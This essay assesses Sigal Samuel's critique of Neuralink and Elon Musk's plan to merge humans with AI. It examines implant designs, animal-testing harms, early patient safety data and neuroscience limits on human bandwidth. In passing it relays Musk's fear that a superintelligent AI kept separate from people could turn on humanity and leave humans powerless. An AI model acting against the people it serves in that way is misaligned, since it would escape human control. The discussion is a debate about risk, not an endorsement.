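# Sigal Samuel's critique of Elon Musk's plan to merge humans with AI

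## How is merging with AI supposed to protect people from it?

Elon Musk wants to protect people from very capable artificial intelligence by joining their brains to it. He founded Neuralink in 2016 partly for this purpose. The company makes brain implants, and its first recipients are people with paralysis. In October 2023, Vox journalist Sigal Samuel published "Elon Musk wants to merge humans with AI ...", which argued that the goal of merging humans with AI had led Neuralink to a more dangerous implant than its patients need. Musk has explained that goal only in pieces since 2017, mostly in interviews.

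A brain-computer interface, or BCI, connects the brain to a computer by reading the brain's signals or stimulating it. Neuralink's is a penetrating implant, meaning its electrodes enter brain tissue. The company presented the design publicly on 16 July 2019, and Digital Watch's *Elon Musk's Neuralink reveals work on brain-machine interfaces* describes how it works. A surgical robot inserts thin, flexible threads into the brain, steering around blood vessels. Electrodes on the threads record neurons' electrical activity. A chip four millimetres square detects "spikes", the brief pulses with which neurons signal, and sends them in compact form to a controller outside the skull. The electrodes can also send pulses into the brain.

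Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first patient in January 2024. The journalist Ashlee Vance reports in *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, that the threads sit in Arbaugh's motor cortex, which directs movement, and that he moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Merging with AI would go much further, joining a human brain to an AI system so closely that the two work as one mind. Musk also calls this "symbiosis".

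The merger is meant to protect people from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The control problem is how to keep an AI acting as people intend when it is more capable than they are. Musk explained the worry to the news site Axios in November 2018 by saying that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats and zoos. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he calls that "one possible outcome for us". He had at first preferred not to build superintelligence at all, but by 2017 he had concluded that his warnings were having no effect and that the remaining choice was to help develop AI well.

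### The argument in five steps

Musk has not published the case as a formal argument. Assembled from the interviews, it goes like this:

1. AI will come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
2. People who cannot keep up will be useless to it, or powerless before it.
3. What chiefly stops people from keeping up is the slow link between brain and computer, above all on the way out of the brain.
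4. A fast enough link would make the AI part of the person, and no longer a separate thing with aims of its own.
5. So if everyone who wants such a link can have one, decisions about the future stay in human hands.

Musk treats the first step as obvious and spends little time on it. The second covers two problems, which he named together at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017. He said a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017), and he has never claimed more than that "maybe". The usefulness problem is that people may have nothing left to contribute, even if the AI is perfectly friendly. At the same event, he also urged governments to watch AI development closely, according to World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017).

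Musk spends most of his explanation on the third step. Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection carries per second. Musk said in Dubai that computers communicate at a trillion bits per second and people, who have to speak or type, at about ten, according to the design magazine Dezeen. At those rates, a person would need about three thousand years to send what a computer sends in one second. Input is less of a problem than output because the eyes take in a whole screen at a glance. Musk thinks output has got worse as people have moved from typing with ten fingers to typing with two thumbs on a phone.

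Musk's complaint is that speech loses meaning as well as being slow. A speaker has to compress a concept into a few syllables and hope that the listener unpacks them into something similar, and a good deal gets lost. But Musk has conceded that compressing thoughts may be good for people, since it makes them work out what matters in what they want to say. He expects that they would become more long-winded with more bandwidth.

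The protection is supposed to come from the fourth step. Musk claims that once the link between a person and an AI is fast enough, the two will no longer be separate. A link that is merely faster than a keyboard, even a brain implant, would not achieve this. If the link is too slow, he argues, the AI will go its own way, and the more separate it is from people, "the more likely it is to turn on us". With "tight symbiosis", there would be no separate AI to turn on people.

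Musk fears a rogue AI, but he also fears that a small group of people will monopolise an AI that humans can control. He told Axios that the long-term aim was a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not hold it all in purely digital form. He helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI with Sam Altman in 2015 for the same reason, believing that if many people have great power, no single one of them can easily do harm with it. Neuralink was meant to apply this idea to merging with AI as well as building it.

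This step requires the implants to be widespread and to arrive in time, since Musk did not want superintelligence to get far ahead of the interface. At the July 2019 launch he presented the implant as optional, which is slightly odd, because if the second premise is true, anyone who declines it gets left behind.

### A third layer of the mind

The fullest sympathetic account of all this is *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an essay of about 38,000 words on Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why. Urban interviewed Musk and the Neuralink team for it in 2017. The essay covers the fourth step, which Musk explains least in his talks, and centers its explanation on his phrase "digital tertiary layer".

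Musk's argument starts with two layers of the brain. The older limbic system supplies hunger, fear and desire, and the cortex reasons and plans. A computer would be the third layer, and Musk argues that in one sense it already is. People carry phones that answer questions, store their photographs and send their words around the world, and they feel the loss when they leave them at home. This already makes them cyborgs, but with a poor connection to their devices, which Musk calls a "tiny straw". On this view, an implant would move the device from the pocket to the head and improve the connection, without changing anything fundamental.

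The safety argument needs the other, much stronger sense. When the limbic system produces hunger, people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Musk expects people to identify with an AI in the same way if the interface is good enough. The AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system. When it solved a problem, the person would feel that they had solved it. When it disagreed with a plan, the disagreement would feel like their own doubt, and debating it would feel like thinking.

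Urban struggled to keep this idea clear in his mind. He writes that he understood it one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he left them both confused. He kept picturing an AI that talks to him inside his head instead of an AI that is him. He also raised the concern with Musk that even with a very fast link, a computer would still think far faster than a brain. Musk agreed that the plan would not solve every problem but defended it as "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

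That is a modest defence of a plan that, in the same conversation, was meant to end with "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" deciding the future together. Even if a person experiences an AI as part of themselves, it might still have goals of its own, and the essay offers little explanation of why it would not. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav calls Urban's essay the most thorough case for BCIs as a help with AI safety, but could not find a clear account in it of how merging is supposed to work.

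### Three ways a BCI might help

The claim that "BCIs will help with AI risk" can mean at least three things. niplav takes these meanings from a 2021 post by Robbo, who calls them enhancement, merge and alignment aid.

Enhancement means making people smarter, and it can work without putting the AI in anyone's head. Someone with an implant might look up facts during a conversation, hold eleven items in mind instead of seven, or pass a complicated idea to a colleague without having to explain it. Smarter people might then solve the control problem through ordinary research. If the gains were enormous, they might not need to build superintelligent machines.

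Merging is the fusion that Urban describes, in which the AI and the person stop being two parties.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) could serve as an alignment aid while the person and the AI stay separate. An aligned AI has goals that fit what people want, and one difficulty in building it is finding out what they want in enough detail. An AI might show a person with an implant a range of possible outcomes, use the person's brain signals to tell how desirable each one seems, and then look for ways to reach the best of them. The implant would supply data about human values, but making the AI act on those values would still be hard.

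These proposals would require very different amounts of surgery. A few volunteers could in principle provide brain data, and a few hundred enhanced researchers might be enough to speed up safety work. Musk's version requires implants in a large share of humanity, mostly healthy people, because otherwise ordinary people would have no part in the "democratization". In 2017 and 2018 he clearly meant merging, but his statements since then have been less consistent.

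### Has the aim changed?

In August 2024, some months after Arbaugh's operation, Musk discussed merging at length in *Elon Musk* (2024), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. His long-term aim was still to improve the symbiosis of humans and AI by raising bandwidth. He now estimated that human output averages less than one bit per second over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). The estimate is rough, since a token usually carries several bits, but an error of that size hardly matters when he hopes to raise the rate by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

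Musk's explanation of why bandwidth would help had shifted, though. He asked Fridman to imagine wanting to make a plant happy when the plant is "not saying a lot". To a fast computer, he suggested, a person communicates about as little as a tree. If people could output more, AI could better align with the collective will of humanity. This explanation assumes that the AI already wants to help and lacks only information, so the implant would serve more to align AI with people than to merge them with it.

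Musk also suggested why an AI might go on caring what people want. He said the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but spends most of its effort trying to please it. Perhaps a benign AI would do the same for humans, who would serve as its "source of will". This repeats his idea of AI as a tertiary layer, but now assumes that the AI is benign. Asked whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety, he said it was an idea that "may help" but declined to call it a sure thing.

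He was also firmer about who should get implants first. In 2017 he had told Urban that people without disabilities might be using the technology in eight to ten years. In 2024 he said that patients should come first, because the risk can't be eliminated and they have the most to gain from taking it. Healthy people should wait until thousands of patients have used the implants safely for years, he said. But Neuralink intended to do more than restore patients' lost abilities, because it wanted them to communicate faster than any healthy person can.

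By 2026, the medical and superhuman promises were the most prominent. In June, The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) reported claims that the implant would restore speech, sight and walking and one day confer "superhuman cybernetic abilities". Vance's story still presents Musk as a believer in the merger, but Musk proposed a different remedy when the subject was control. According to a summary by forum user SmokingJoe (2026) in *Elon Musk on AI*, he told The Economist in July that he doubted humans would still be in charge in ten years, and proposed that rival AI laboratories inspect each other's models for a week or two before release. The summary doesn't mention implants, though it may have left them out.

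In October Musk returned to his old warning that humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one). This time he allowed that the role could count as success if superintelligence then spread beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). Mark's *Elon Musk* (2026) quotes his November post, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". If he meant it literally, the timing condition has already failed, because superintelligence arrived while the interface was still being used to move cursors.

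Symbiosis is still the stated goal, but the claim that it would keep people in control has grown weaker, and it is hard to find Musk making that claim in 2026.

### Who else wants to merge

Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion. In a 2017 blog post he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". As The Debrief recounts it, his reasoning was more about rivalry than bandwidth: two species that both want to dominate a planet will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team". Altman thought the merge had already begun, with people's attachment to their devices, and would get stranger. More recently he has written of tools to "augment and elevate people", a change of tone that The Nation (2026) treats with some suspicion.

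He also co-founded Merge Labs, a BCI research laboratory named after the idea, whose other founders include the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. In January 2026 OpenAI joined its first funding round, which Bloomberg put at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026); TechInformed gives a valuation of roughly $850 million. The company then had a research programme but no product. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI argues that a BCI with much higher bandwidth would give people a more natural way to use AI and would extend human ability and agency, but it does not list protection from AI among its reasons for investing.

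Others still argue that merging with AI would protect people. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, holds that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". In September 2026, the inventor Ray Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes Subsense as a possible competitor to Neuralink that would need no surgery. Even someone who accepts all five of Musk's steps may therefore not have to accept threads in the cortex.

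## What does Samuel's article argue, and does the argument hold?

Vox published Samuel's article on 16 October 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared Neuralink's first human trial that May, and by October the company was recruiting paralysed volunteers for an implant it had tested only on animals. Vox republished the article in January 2024, after Arbaugh's operation.

Samuel argues that patients in Neuralink's trials run an extra risk for a goal that isn't theirs. The article says that paralysed people can already control computers with devices that are gentler on the brain than Neuralink's. According to Samuel, Neuralink had looked into a gentler approach itself, but chose threads that penetrate the brain to get more bandwidth, which it wanted because Musk wants to merge people with AI. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with former employees, the heads of two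 rival firms and an ethicist. Neuralink did not respond to Samuel's request for comment.

### Gentler ways into the brain

In 2004 Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed by a spinal cord injury, received an implant from the research consortium BrainGate and later used it to play Pong. The implant was a "Utah array" of 100 electrodes, about a tenth as many as Neuralink uses. Samuel uses his case to show how much a patient can do with a modest number of electrodes, and it does show that. But the Utah array also penetrates the brain, and it is cruder than Neuralink's implant. According to Neuralink's DJ Seo in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, a pneumatic hammer drives the array's stiff spikes into the brain, and its wires leave through a port in the skin that is a major source of infection. One of Samuel's headings calls Neuralink's method "the most extreme one", which is hard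 to defend when the Utah array is on the same list.

Neuralink's own operation is still serious surgery. A surgeon cuts a hole in the skull and opens the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. A robot then sews 64 threads, each thinner than a hair and carrying 16 electrodes, a few millimetres into the brain. The body of the implant, about the size of a US quarter, plugs the hole.

Synchron, led by Tom Oxley, makes a blood-vessel implant that avoids all of this. *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing* (Landeira-Suquia, Lee et al., 2026) describes the procedure. A doctor feeds a catheter little more than a millimetre wide through the jugular vein to a large vein beside the motor cortex, where a metal mesh tube carrying platinum electrodes expands against the vessel wall. A lead runs back down the vein to a transmitter under the skin. By the time Samuel wrote her article, several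 paralysed people had used the device to text and tweet.

Ben Rapoport, a neurosurgeon who used to work at Neuralink, founded Precision Neuroscience. The company's implant is a thin film that goes in through a slit in the skull and lies on the surface of the brain. It has 1,024 electrodes, the same number as Neuralink's device. Rapoport calls it the "Goldilocks solution". At the time, the film had only recorded brain activity in a handful of patients, and Samuel doesn't report that any paralysed person had controlled anything with it. The evidence that a gentler device could restore a lost ability therefore came from Synchron.

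### Why Neuralink chose threads

Musk himself once favoured reaching the brain through the blood vessels. At the Code Conference in 2016 he said that veins and arteries provide "a complete roadway to all of your neurons", and assured the audience that nobody would have to chop their skull off. Four former employees told Samuel that a Neuralink team then explored the idea by sending a device towards the brain through an artery, and showed that it was feasible. By 2019 the company had rejected this approach in favour of the robot and the threads.

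Hirobumi Watanabe, who led that team in 2018, says bandwidth was the main reason. An implant that stays inside a blood vessel can reach fewer neurons, and Neuralink wanted "more electrodes, more bandwidth". Watanabe was well placed to know this, but it was his project that lost, and he called the decision "rather sad" and thought the company had given up too quickly. Still, nobody at Neuralink has offered a different explanation, and his fits everything else that is public about the design.

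The argument is weaker where it moves from bandwidth to the merger. Watanabe believes Neuralink wanted bandwidth because Musk wanted a general-purpose interface that would let people merge with AI. He is inferring his employer's motives, though the inference is reasonable. Neuralink's stated mission is to help patients today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Marcello Ienca, a neuroethicist in Munich, told Samuel he knew of no other company that was planning trials of medical brain implants while publicly promising to enhance cognition.

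But there was also a medical reason to want bandwidth. In Neuralink's white paper, *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels*, which lists him as its only author, Musk (2019) argued that doctors had not widely adopted BCIs partly because the devices recorded from too few neurons. He wrote that electrodes on the brain's surface average the activity of thousands of neurons and can't record signals from deep in the brain.

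Outside specialists shared some of this frustration. Kirsch, Ajiboye and Miller (2019), in *The Reconnecting the Hand and Arm with Brain (ReHAB) Commentary*, complained that the penetrating arrays in earlier patients stopped recording too soon, had too few electrodes and covered too little of the brain. They wanted to give paralysed people back the use of their arms, and a company with no interest in AI might have sought more electrodes for the same reason.

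Musk also helps Samuel's case by conceding in the white paper that researchers had already enabled people to control cursors, robotic limbs and speech synthesisers with no more than 256 electrodes. One of the cursor studies he cites used electrodes on the surface of the brain. He mentions blood vessels only as something for the robot to avoid and doesn't consider putting an implant inside one, so Neuralink's published case for threads is only a case against surface implants and older penetrating ones.

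### Would a gentler implant work as well?

Samuel's argument depends on an ethical rule from Ienca, who says that under international research ethics guidelines, it is unethical to use a more invasive technology if a less invasive one can achieve the same performance. Neuralink could accept this rule but argue that it doesn't apply because less invasive technologies can't match its device's performance.

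Rapoport and Oxley both think patients don't need what the threads provide. Rapoport says that electrodes entering the brain always do some damage and aren't needed to restore speech and movement. Oxley says Synchron could get more bandwidth by shrinking its device and going into deeper vessels, but stopped once it had "enough signal to solve a problem for a patient". They may well be right, but they run rival firms, and each has concluded that patients need about as much signal as his own product delivers.

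Vanessa Tolosa, a Neuralink co-founder, has since moved from Neuralink to Precision, as Rapoport did (Precision Neuroscience, 2025). This is slight evidence that people who know Neuralink's threads well see promise in Precision's film, but people change jobs for many reasons.

The physics supports implanting electrodes, as Neuralink does, at least for signal quality. Seo compares recording from outside the brain to standing outside a football stadium, where you can tell roughly how the game is going from the cheers but would need a microphone next to the huddle to hear what the players are saying. An electrode can pick out an individual neuron only within about 100 microns, the width of a hair. A thread electrode usually picks up two or three neurons within that range.

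Synchron's stent can't get that close. It sits in a vein between two layers of the dura, which Landeira-Suquia and colleagues put at 0.36 millimetres thick on average, more than three times Seo's limit. The stent almost certainly records the combined activity of many neurons. John, Opie and colleagues (2018), in *Signal quality of simultaneously recorded endovascular, subdural and epidural signals are comparable*, found that signals from inside a vessel were about as good as those from electrodes just under or just over the dura. Oxley co-wrote the study, which doesn't establish how a stent compares with a penetrating implant.

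A richer signal is only worth extra risk if the patient can do more with it. Neuralink's own staff say something close to this. Asked how much it helps to place an electrode next to a neuron, Seo said it "depends on what you want to do with it" and added that surface electrodes can do an incredible amount. Matthew MacDougall, the company's head neurosurgeon, thinks people make too much of opening the skull. OODA Loop quotes him as saying, "The question is, 'What benefit can we provide?'" Ienca could agree with that, but answering the question would require comparing what patients achieve with each kind of implant, and in October 2023 Neuralink had no patients. Samuel's claim that the threads were needlessly risky was plausible, but nobody could have established it at the time.

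Some animal research supports Watanabe's complaint that Neuralink gave up too soon. Landeira-Suquia and colleagues describe a pig experiment in which wires in small cortical veins recorded clearer and more localised signals than wires in the large vein that Synchron uses. Physics World reports that researchers at Stanford and Harvard placed an ultra-flexible probe in rodent brain vessels less than 100 microns wide, without open surgery. Neither result amounts to a product, and small vessels are easier to pierce. Blood-vessel implants can also cause clots or make the vessel wall thicken until it narrows the channel.

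The merger goal doesn't favor threads as clearly as Samuel assumes, a difficulty she doesn't raise. Musk's plan needs implants in a large share of humanity, and Oxley told Fortune (2024) that no treatment requiring open brain surgery has ever scaled up. On that count, a catheter would suit the plan better. Neuralink plans to address this with a robot. Seo says there are too few neurosurgeons to treat millions of people, and hopes for a machine that does the surgery within minutes at one click.

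High bandwidth may not require penetrating the brain either. Neurotech Reports' *Columbia University Spinoff Raises Stakes in BCI Market* describes BISC, a chip that sits on the brain's surface. Its developers promise a high-bandwidth link between the brain and AI.

Musk's motive is a separate question from the physical risk to patients, since the threads would damage just as much tissue if he had never mentioned AI. The motive matters more for trust. Oxley suspects that patients' interests will "probably" clash with the aim of symbiosis, and a company pursuing both has to make many small design decisions that outsiders never see.

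### The animals

Samuel's evidence of actual harm comes from Neuralink's animal experiments, most of it from a December 2022 Reuters investigation. In 2021 the company implanted devices of the wrong size in 25 of 60 pigs, then killed all 25. Staff told Reuters that they could have avoided the mistake with more time to prepare. According to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink under federal investigation for animal testing practices*, the company had to repeat the experiment with 36 sheep, and Reuters counted four experiments spoiled by human error, involving 86 pigs and two monkeys. The Business Standard's *Musk's Neuralink faces federal probe, employee backlash over animal tests*, a reprint of the Reuters report, gives a total of about 1,500 animals killed by Neuralink since 2018, including more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. Employees blamed pressure from Musk to move faster.

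Veterinary records describe two monkeys that staff put down after implant surgery. Part of one monkey's device broke off during the operation, and the animal scratched and pulled at the implant until some of it came loose and infection set in. The other bled into her brain, and the implant left parts of her cortex "tattered".

These cases support two different complaints. The pig cases are evidence of haste, and a company in a hurry could just as easily implant a film or stent of the wrong size. Only the bleeding monkey bears directly on Samuel's claim that invasive methods by their nature can damage the brain, and one animal is little evidence of how often that happens.

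The US agriculture secretary told lawmakers in a letter that the department's inspection had found no breaches of animal-welfare rules at Neuralink, except for a 2019 event that the company had reported itself, according to Popular Science's *Why scientists are worried about Neuralink*. Samuel mentions the department's investigation but not this outcome. The finding doesn't refute the employees, because a laboratory can follow the welfare rules and still botch an operation, but readers of the article should know about it.

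The FDA told Vox that it approves a human trial when the company has minimised the risks and explained them to the volunteers, and when the likely benefits outweigh those risks. This is a real safeguard, but it doesn't settle the dispute over threads, because the standard as described to Vox doesn't cover whether another firm's implant could deliver the same benefits more safely. The FDA also counts "the value of the knowledge to be gained" as a benefit, so it already accepts that volunteers take on some risk for other people's sake.

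Before anyone had received the implant, MacDougall said in Huberman Lab's *Dr. Matthew MacDougall* that the operation was much safer than many approved ones he routinely performs, and that he would have it himself.

### If the implants work

Samuel never argues that merging with AI would fail to protect people from superintelligence, only calling the idea "fantastical". The fears in the last section, "What if Neuralink's approach works too well?", mostly assume that high-bandwidth implants will succeed. At the end, Samuel contrasts a "hypothetical all-powerful AI" with the "very real risks" of symbiosis. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming, and that a merger would help, could accept everything in the article about threads and stents and still want Neuralink to continue.

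Samuel's main fear is for mental privacy. Some employers already use caps to scan workers' brainwaves for emotional states. Police in India have used "brain fingerprinting", which looks for the brain's automatic response to a face or phrase the suspect recognises, since 2003. Singapore's police bought the technology in 2013, and Florida's state police signed a contract for it in 2014. Samuel calls the science questionable, but worries that the right not to incriminate oneself would mean little if the authorities could access a suspect's thoughts.

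None of these examples needs an implant, so they are better evidence of what employers and police would like to do than of what Neuralink would let them do. An implant could in principle reveal much more, perhaps more than its wearer expects. MacDougall notes that researchers have decoded speech from the part of the brain that controls hand movement, where Neuralink puts its threads.

A 2020 argument extends the fear of state surveillance. Dictatorships have had to guess who is disloyal, and some have fallen because they guessed wrong. A government that could read or change its subjects' attitudes through BCIs could stop opposition before anyone acted on it, and totalitarian rule might then last indefinitely. This requires nearly everyone to have an implant, as Musk's plan does.

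Hacking is a nearer problem. Neuroethicists call it "brainjacking" when an attacker intercepts an implant's wireless connection and alters the signals going into the brain, perhaps to make the person depressed or compliant. Ienca said in 2019 that this was still hypothetical, but that proof-of-concept studies had shown it was possible without much sophistication. Neuralink's implant uses Bluetooth. Seo says the company chose it because every phone and computer has it, and that the company intends to replace it. The implant's electrodes can stimulate the brain as well as record from it. When the implant only reads movement signals, an attacker could steal the data or interfere with the cursor, but not change the wearer's mood.

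The last case in the article has already happened. A woman with epilepsy received a BCI and came to feel that "it became me." When its manufacturer went bankrupt, she had to have it removed. "I lost myself," she said, crying. A patient with Synchron's stent or Precision's film could suffer the same loss if the manufacturer failed, because her loss had nothing to do with bandwidth or electrode depth.

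## How much danger does extra bandwidth bring, and how much speed does it buy?

When Samuel's article appeared, nobody had a Neuralink implant. More than 30 people have received one since, so there is now some evidence about the trade-off she objected to, which was giving up safety for bandwidth. The evidence about risk is thin, and much of it comes from implant companies. The evidence about speed is much better, and it is a bigger problem for Musk than anything in Samuel's article.

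### Neuralink's first 30 patients

The FDA turned down Neuralink's first application for a human trial in 2022. According to RTTNews, the agency was reportedly worried about the lithium battery, about the implant's tiny wires migrating to other areas of the brain, and about whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging brain tissue. It approved a trial the next year.

In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation on 28 January 2024, many of the implant's threads did move, but they slipped out of his brain rather than deeper into it. Neuralink disclosed this in May, and press reports put the loss at about 85% of the threads. Arbaugh's control of the cursor got worse. Neuralink did not operate again. Its engineers changed the software to use the combined activity of groups of neurons instead of the spikes of single ones, and the company reported that his cursor became faster than it had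 been at the start.

Neuralink has reported no injury to Arbaugh from the slipping threads, so the slippage is weak evidence of brain damage. It better supports Samuel's other claim, that patients don't need so much bandwidth. With new software, the roughly 150 electrodes still in place worked better than the full thousand had with the old software. But the new software might have worked even better if every thread had stayed in place.

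Twelve people had the implant by September 2025 and 21 by early 2026. Founded reports that, at that point, Neuralink said nobody had suffered a serious side effect linked to the implant. That is good news, but 21 people are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If the true rate of serious harm were 13%, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no cases in a group that size. About nine of the 21 had also had the implant for less than half a year.

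In June 2026 Neuralink passed threads through the intact dura. In earlier operations, its surgeons had cut the dura open. The new method makes the operation less drastic, but the threads still enter the cortex, which is what Samuel objected to.

In late November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to start a bigger test of its implant, a trial called LINK in patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, according to Dent's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company uses to support its application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, and the company's announcement didn't give the number of participants, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Follow-up will run for 24 months after surgery,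 according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). LINK should give a much better idea of how often the threads hurt people. But because it tests the safety and effectiveness of only one implant, it can't show whether a gentler one would have done as well.

### The other implants' safety record

Synchron has reported on ten patients in two trials. The first, in Australia, followed four people for a year and found no serious adverse events, blocked vessels or shifted stents. The second, in the US, followed six people for a year, and the device caused no deaths or lasting disability. Synchron's record is as clean as Neuralink's but is even weaker evidence. By the same arithmetic as before, zero cases among ten people is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

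The evidence on surface implants is more scattered. A Dutch woman with ALS used one at home for about seven years, which is encouraging, but she is only one person. Precision's film has had US clearance since April 2025, though only for up to 30 days of use. China went further in March 2026 and approved NEO, an implant whose sensors rest on the membrane around the brain, for people paralysed by spinal cord injuries. Space Daily's *China approved the world's first commercial brain implant before Neuralink* (2026) describes it as the first invasive BCI that any national regulator has cleared for use outside trials. A regulator therefore approved a gentler design before any had approved Neuralink's, which helps Samuel's case a little but doesn't replace a published count of complications.

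The most substantial safety record is for an older penetrating implant, the Utah array. In 2023 the BrainGate consortium reported on 14 people who had these arrays implanted for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. The device caused six serious adverse events, but no infections inside the skull, deaths or lasting disability. This is probably the best available reply to Samuel, because Utah arrays are stiffer than Neuralink's threads, and if they rarely do lasting harm, the threads may not either. But the sample is small, and Neuralink's threads could fail in ways that Utah arrays don't, as Arbaugh's did.

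In Frontiers in Neuroscience, Tu (2026) reviews penetrating, surface and blood-vessel implants and finds them hard to compare. The studies are small and sometimes include the same patients. Researchers measure exposure to the implants in different ways, monitor patients incompletely over the long term, and have examined few removed devices. Tu proposes that every trial record a small common set of data, with extra items for each design, and warns against treating any of the designs as generally safe. The warning applies equally to Neuralink's threads, Synchron's stent and Precision's film.

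Samuel's title asks how many brains will be damaged along the way, a warning that remains mostly untested. Neuralink has reported no serious, lasting harm so far, but its group of patients is too small and too recent to settle much. If damage includes any injury to tissue, Rapoport is surely right that every electrode pushed into the brain does some, and a count of serious side effects wouldn't detect it.

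### Ten bits per second

Musk assumes that people have far more to express than they can speak or type. Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that they don't in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron* in January 2025. They reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second.

A bit is the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no choice, so ten bits per second amounts to picking one option out of 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) every second. The figure is a task-relevant information rate, which means it counts only choices that change the result of what someone is doing. Zheng and Meister work it out for a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute:

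2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The last term is surprising because a keyboard has dozens of keys, so a random keystroke would carry five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and each letter carries only about one bit of information on average. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters. Hitting a key harder adds no information, because the text comes out the same. Meister gave The Transmitter a quicker way to reach the same answer, saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

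Musk could object that this measures the fingers, which he wants to bypass. The most important cases are therefore the ones where the fingers do little. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. In a 2023 performance described by The New York Times (2024), Tommy Cherry studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so Cherry took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second, before making his first turn. Memory champions, who only have to look, take in between 5 and 18 bits per second.

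Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. They call the feeling of having much more to say "the Musk illusion". A person could think any one of a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to think them all at once, but the thoughts come one after another. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time.

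This is a serious problem for the third step of Musk's argument, where he blames the slow link between brain and computer. He hopes to raise output at least a thousandfold. If Zheng and Meister are right, that would require having a thousand thoughts at once, or having each one in a thousandth of the time, and a better link wouldn't make either possible. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, similarly says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. But he also says nobody really knows why the limit exists, so it's uncertain whether engineering could overcome it.

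The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own table lists rates from about 5 to 50, including 39 for speech, which comes from a study that measured the information in the sounds of 17 languages. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to measure how predictable each word was in real English conversations, and got 13. Musk's plan fares no better if the rate is 50 than if it is 10.

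### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Counting those signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he called their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, estimates the missing part in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He imagines describing a person's posture with 14 major joint groups, each in one of ten positions, ten times a second. Specifying one of ten positions takes about 3.3 bits, so the total is about 465 bits per second.

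The calculation treats every joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Real bodies are far more predictable, just as real English is more predictable than random typing, so 465 is too high even for posture. It also does little for Musk's case, because he wants people to tell computers what they think, and reporting their posture faster wouldn't help with that. Angle doesn't claim it would, and he accepts that if the low estimates are right, a 1959 modem running at 100 bits per second could transmit anything a person wants to do.

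Angle's better point is that a slow output can still need a detailed recording. A speed camera takes a high-resolution picture to read a number plate of only a few characters, and a camera with eight pixels would be useless. Similarly, an implant may need a great many electrodes to work out a simple intention reliably. Paradromics makes high-data-rate implants, so Angle has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound and strengthens the medical case for Neuralink's threads.

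Angle also argues that people care about more than finishing tasks. Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed people can speak, and could steer a robotic exoskeleton with a few words such as "Siri: sip beer". Angle replies that not everyone wants a beer poured into their mouth, and that people want to feel they are moving for themselves. I/O rates don't capture this, and it is a good reason to build better implants for patients. (ALS patients often lose their speech as well, and Zheng and Meister agree that implants could greatly benefit them.)

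Paradromics' later post, *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, overreaches when it argues that someone deciding things at 10 bits per second couldn't manage even simple daily tasks, because these need continuous control of many joints. Zheng and Meister never claimed that conscious decisions control each joint. They assign fast movement and sensation to an "outer brain" and slow choices to an "inner" one.

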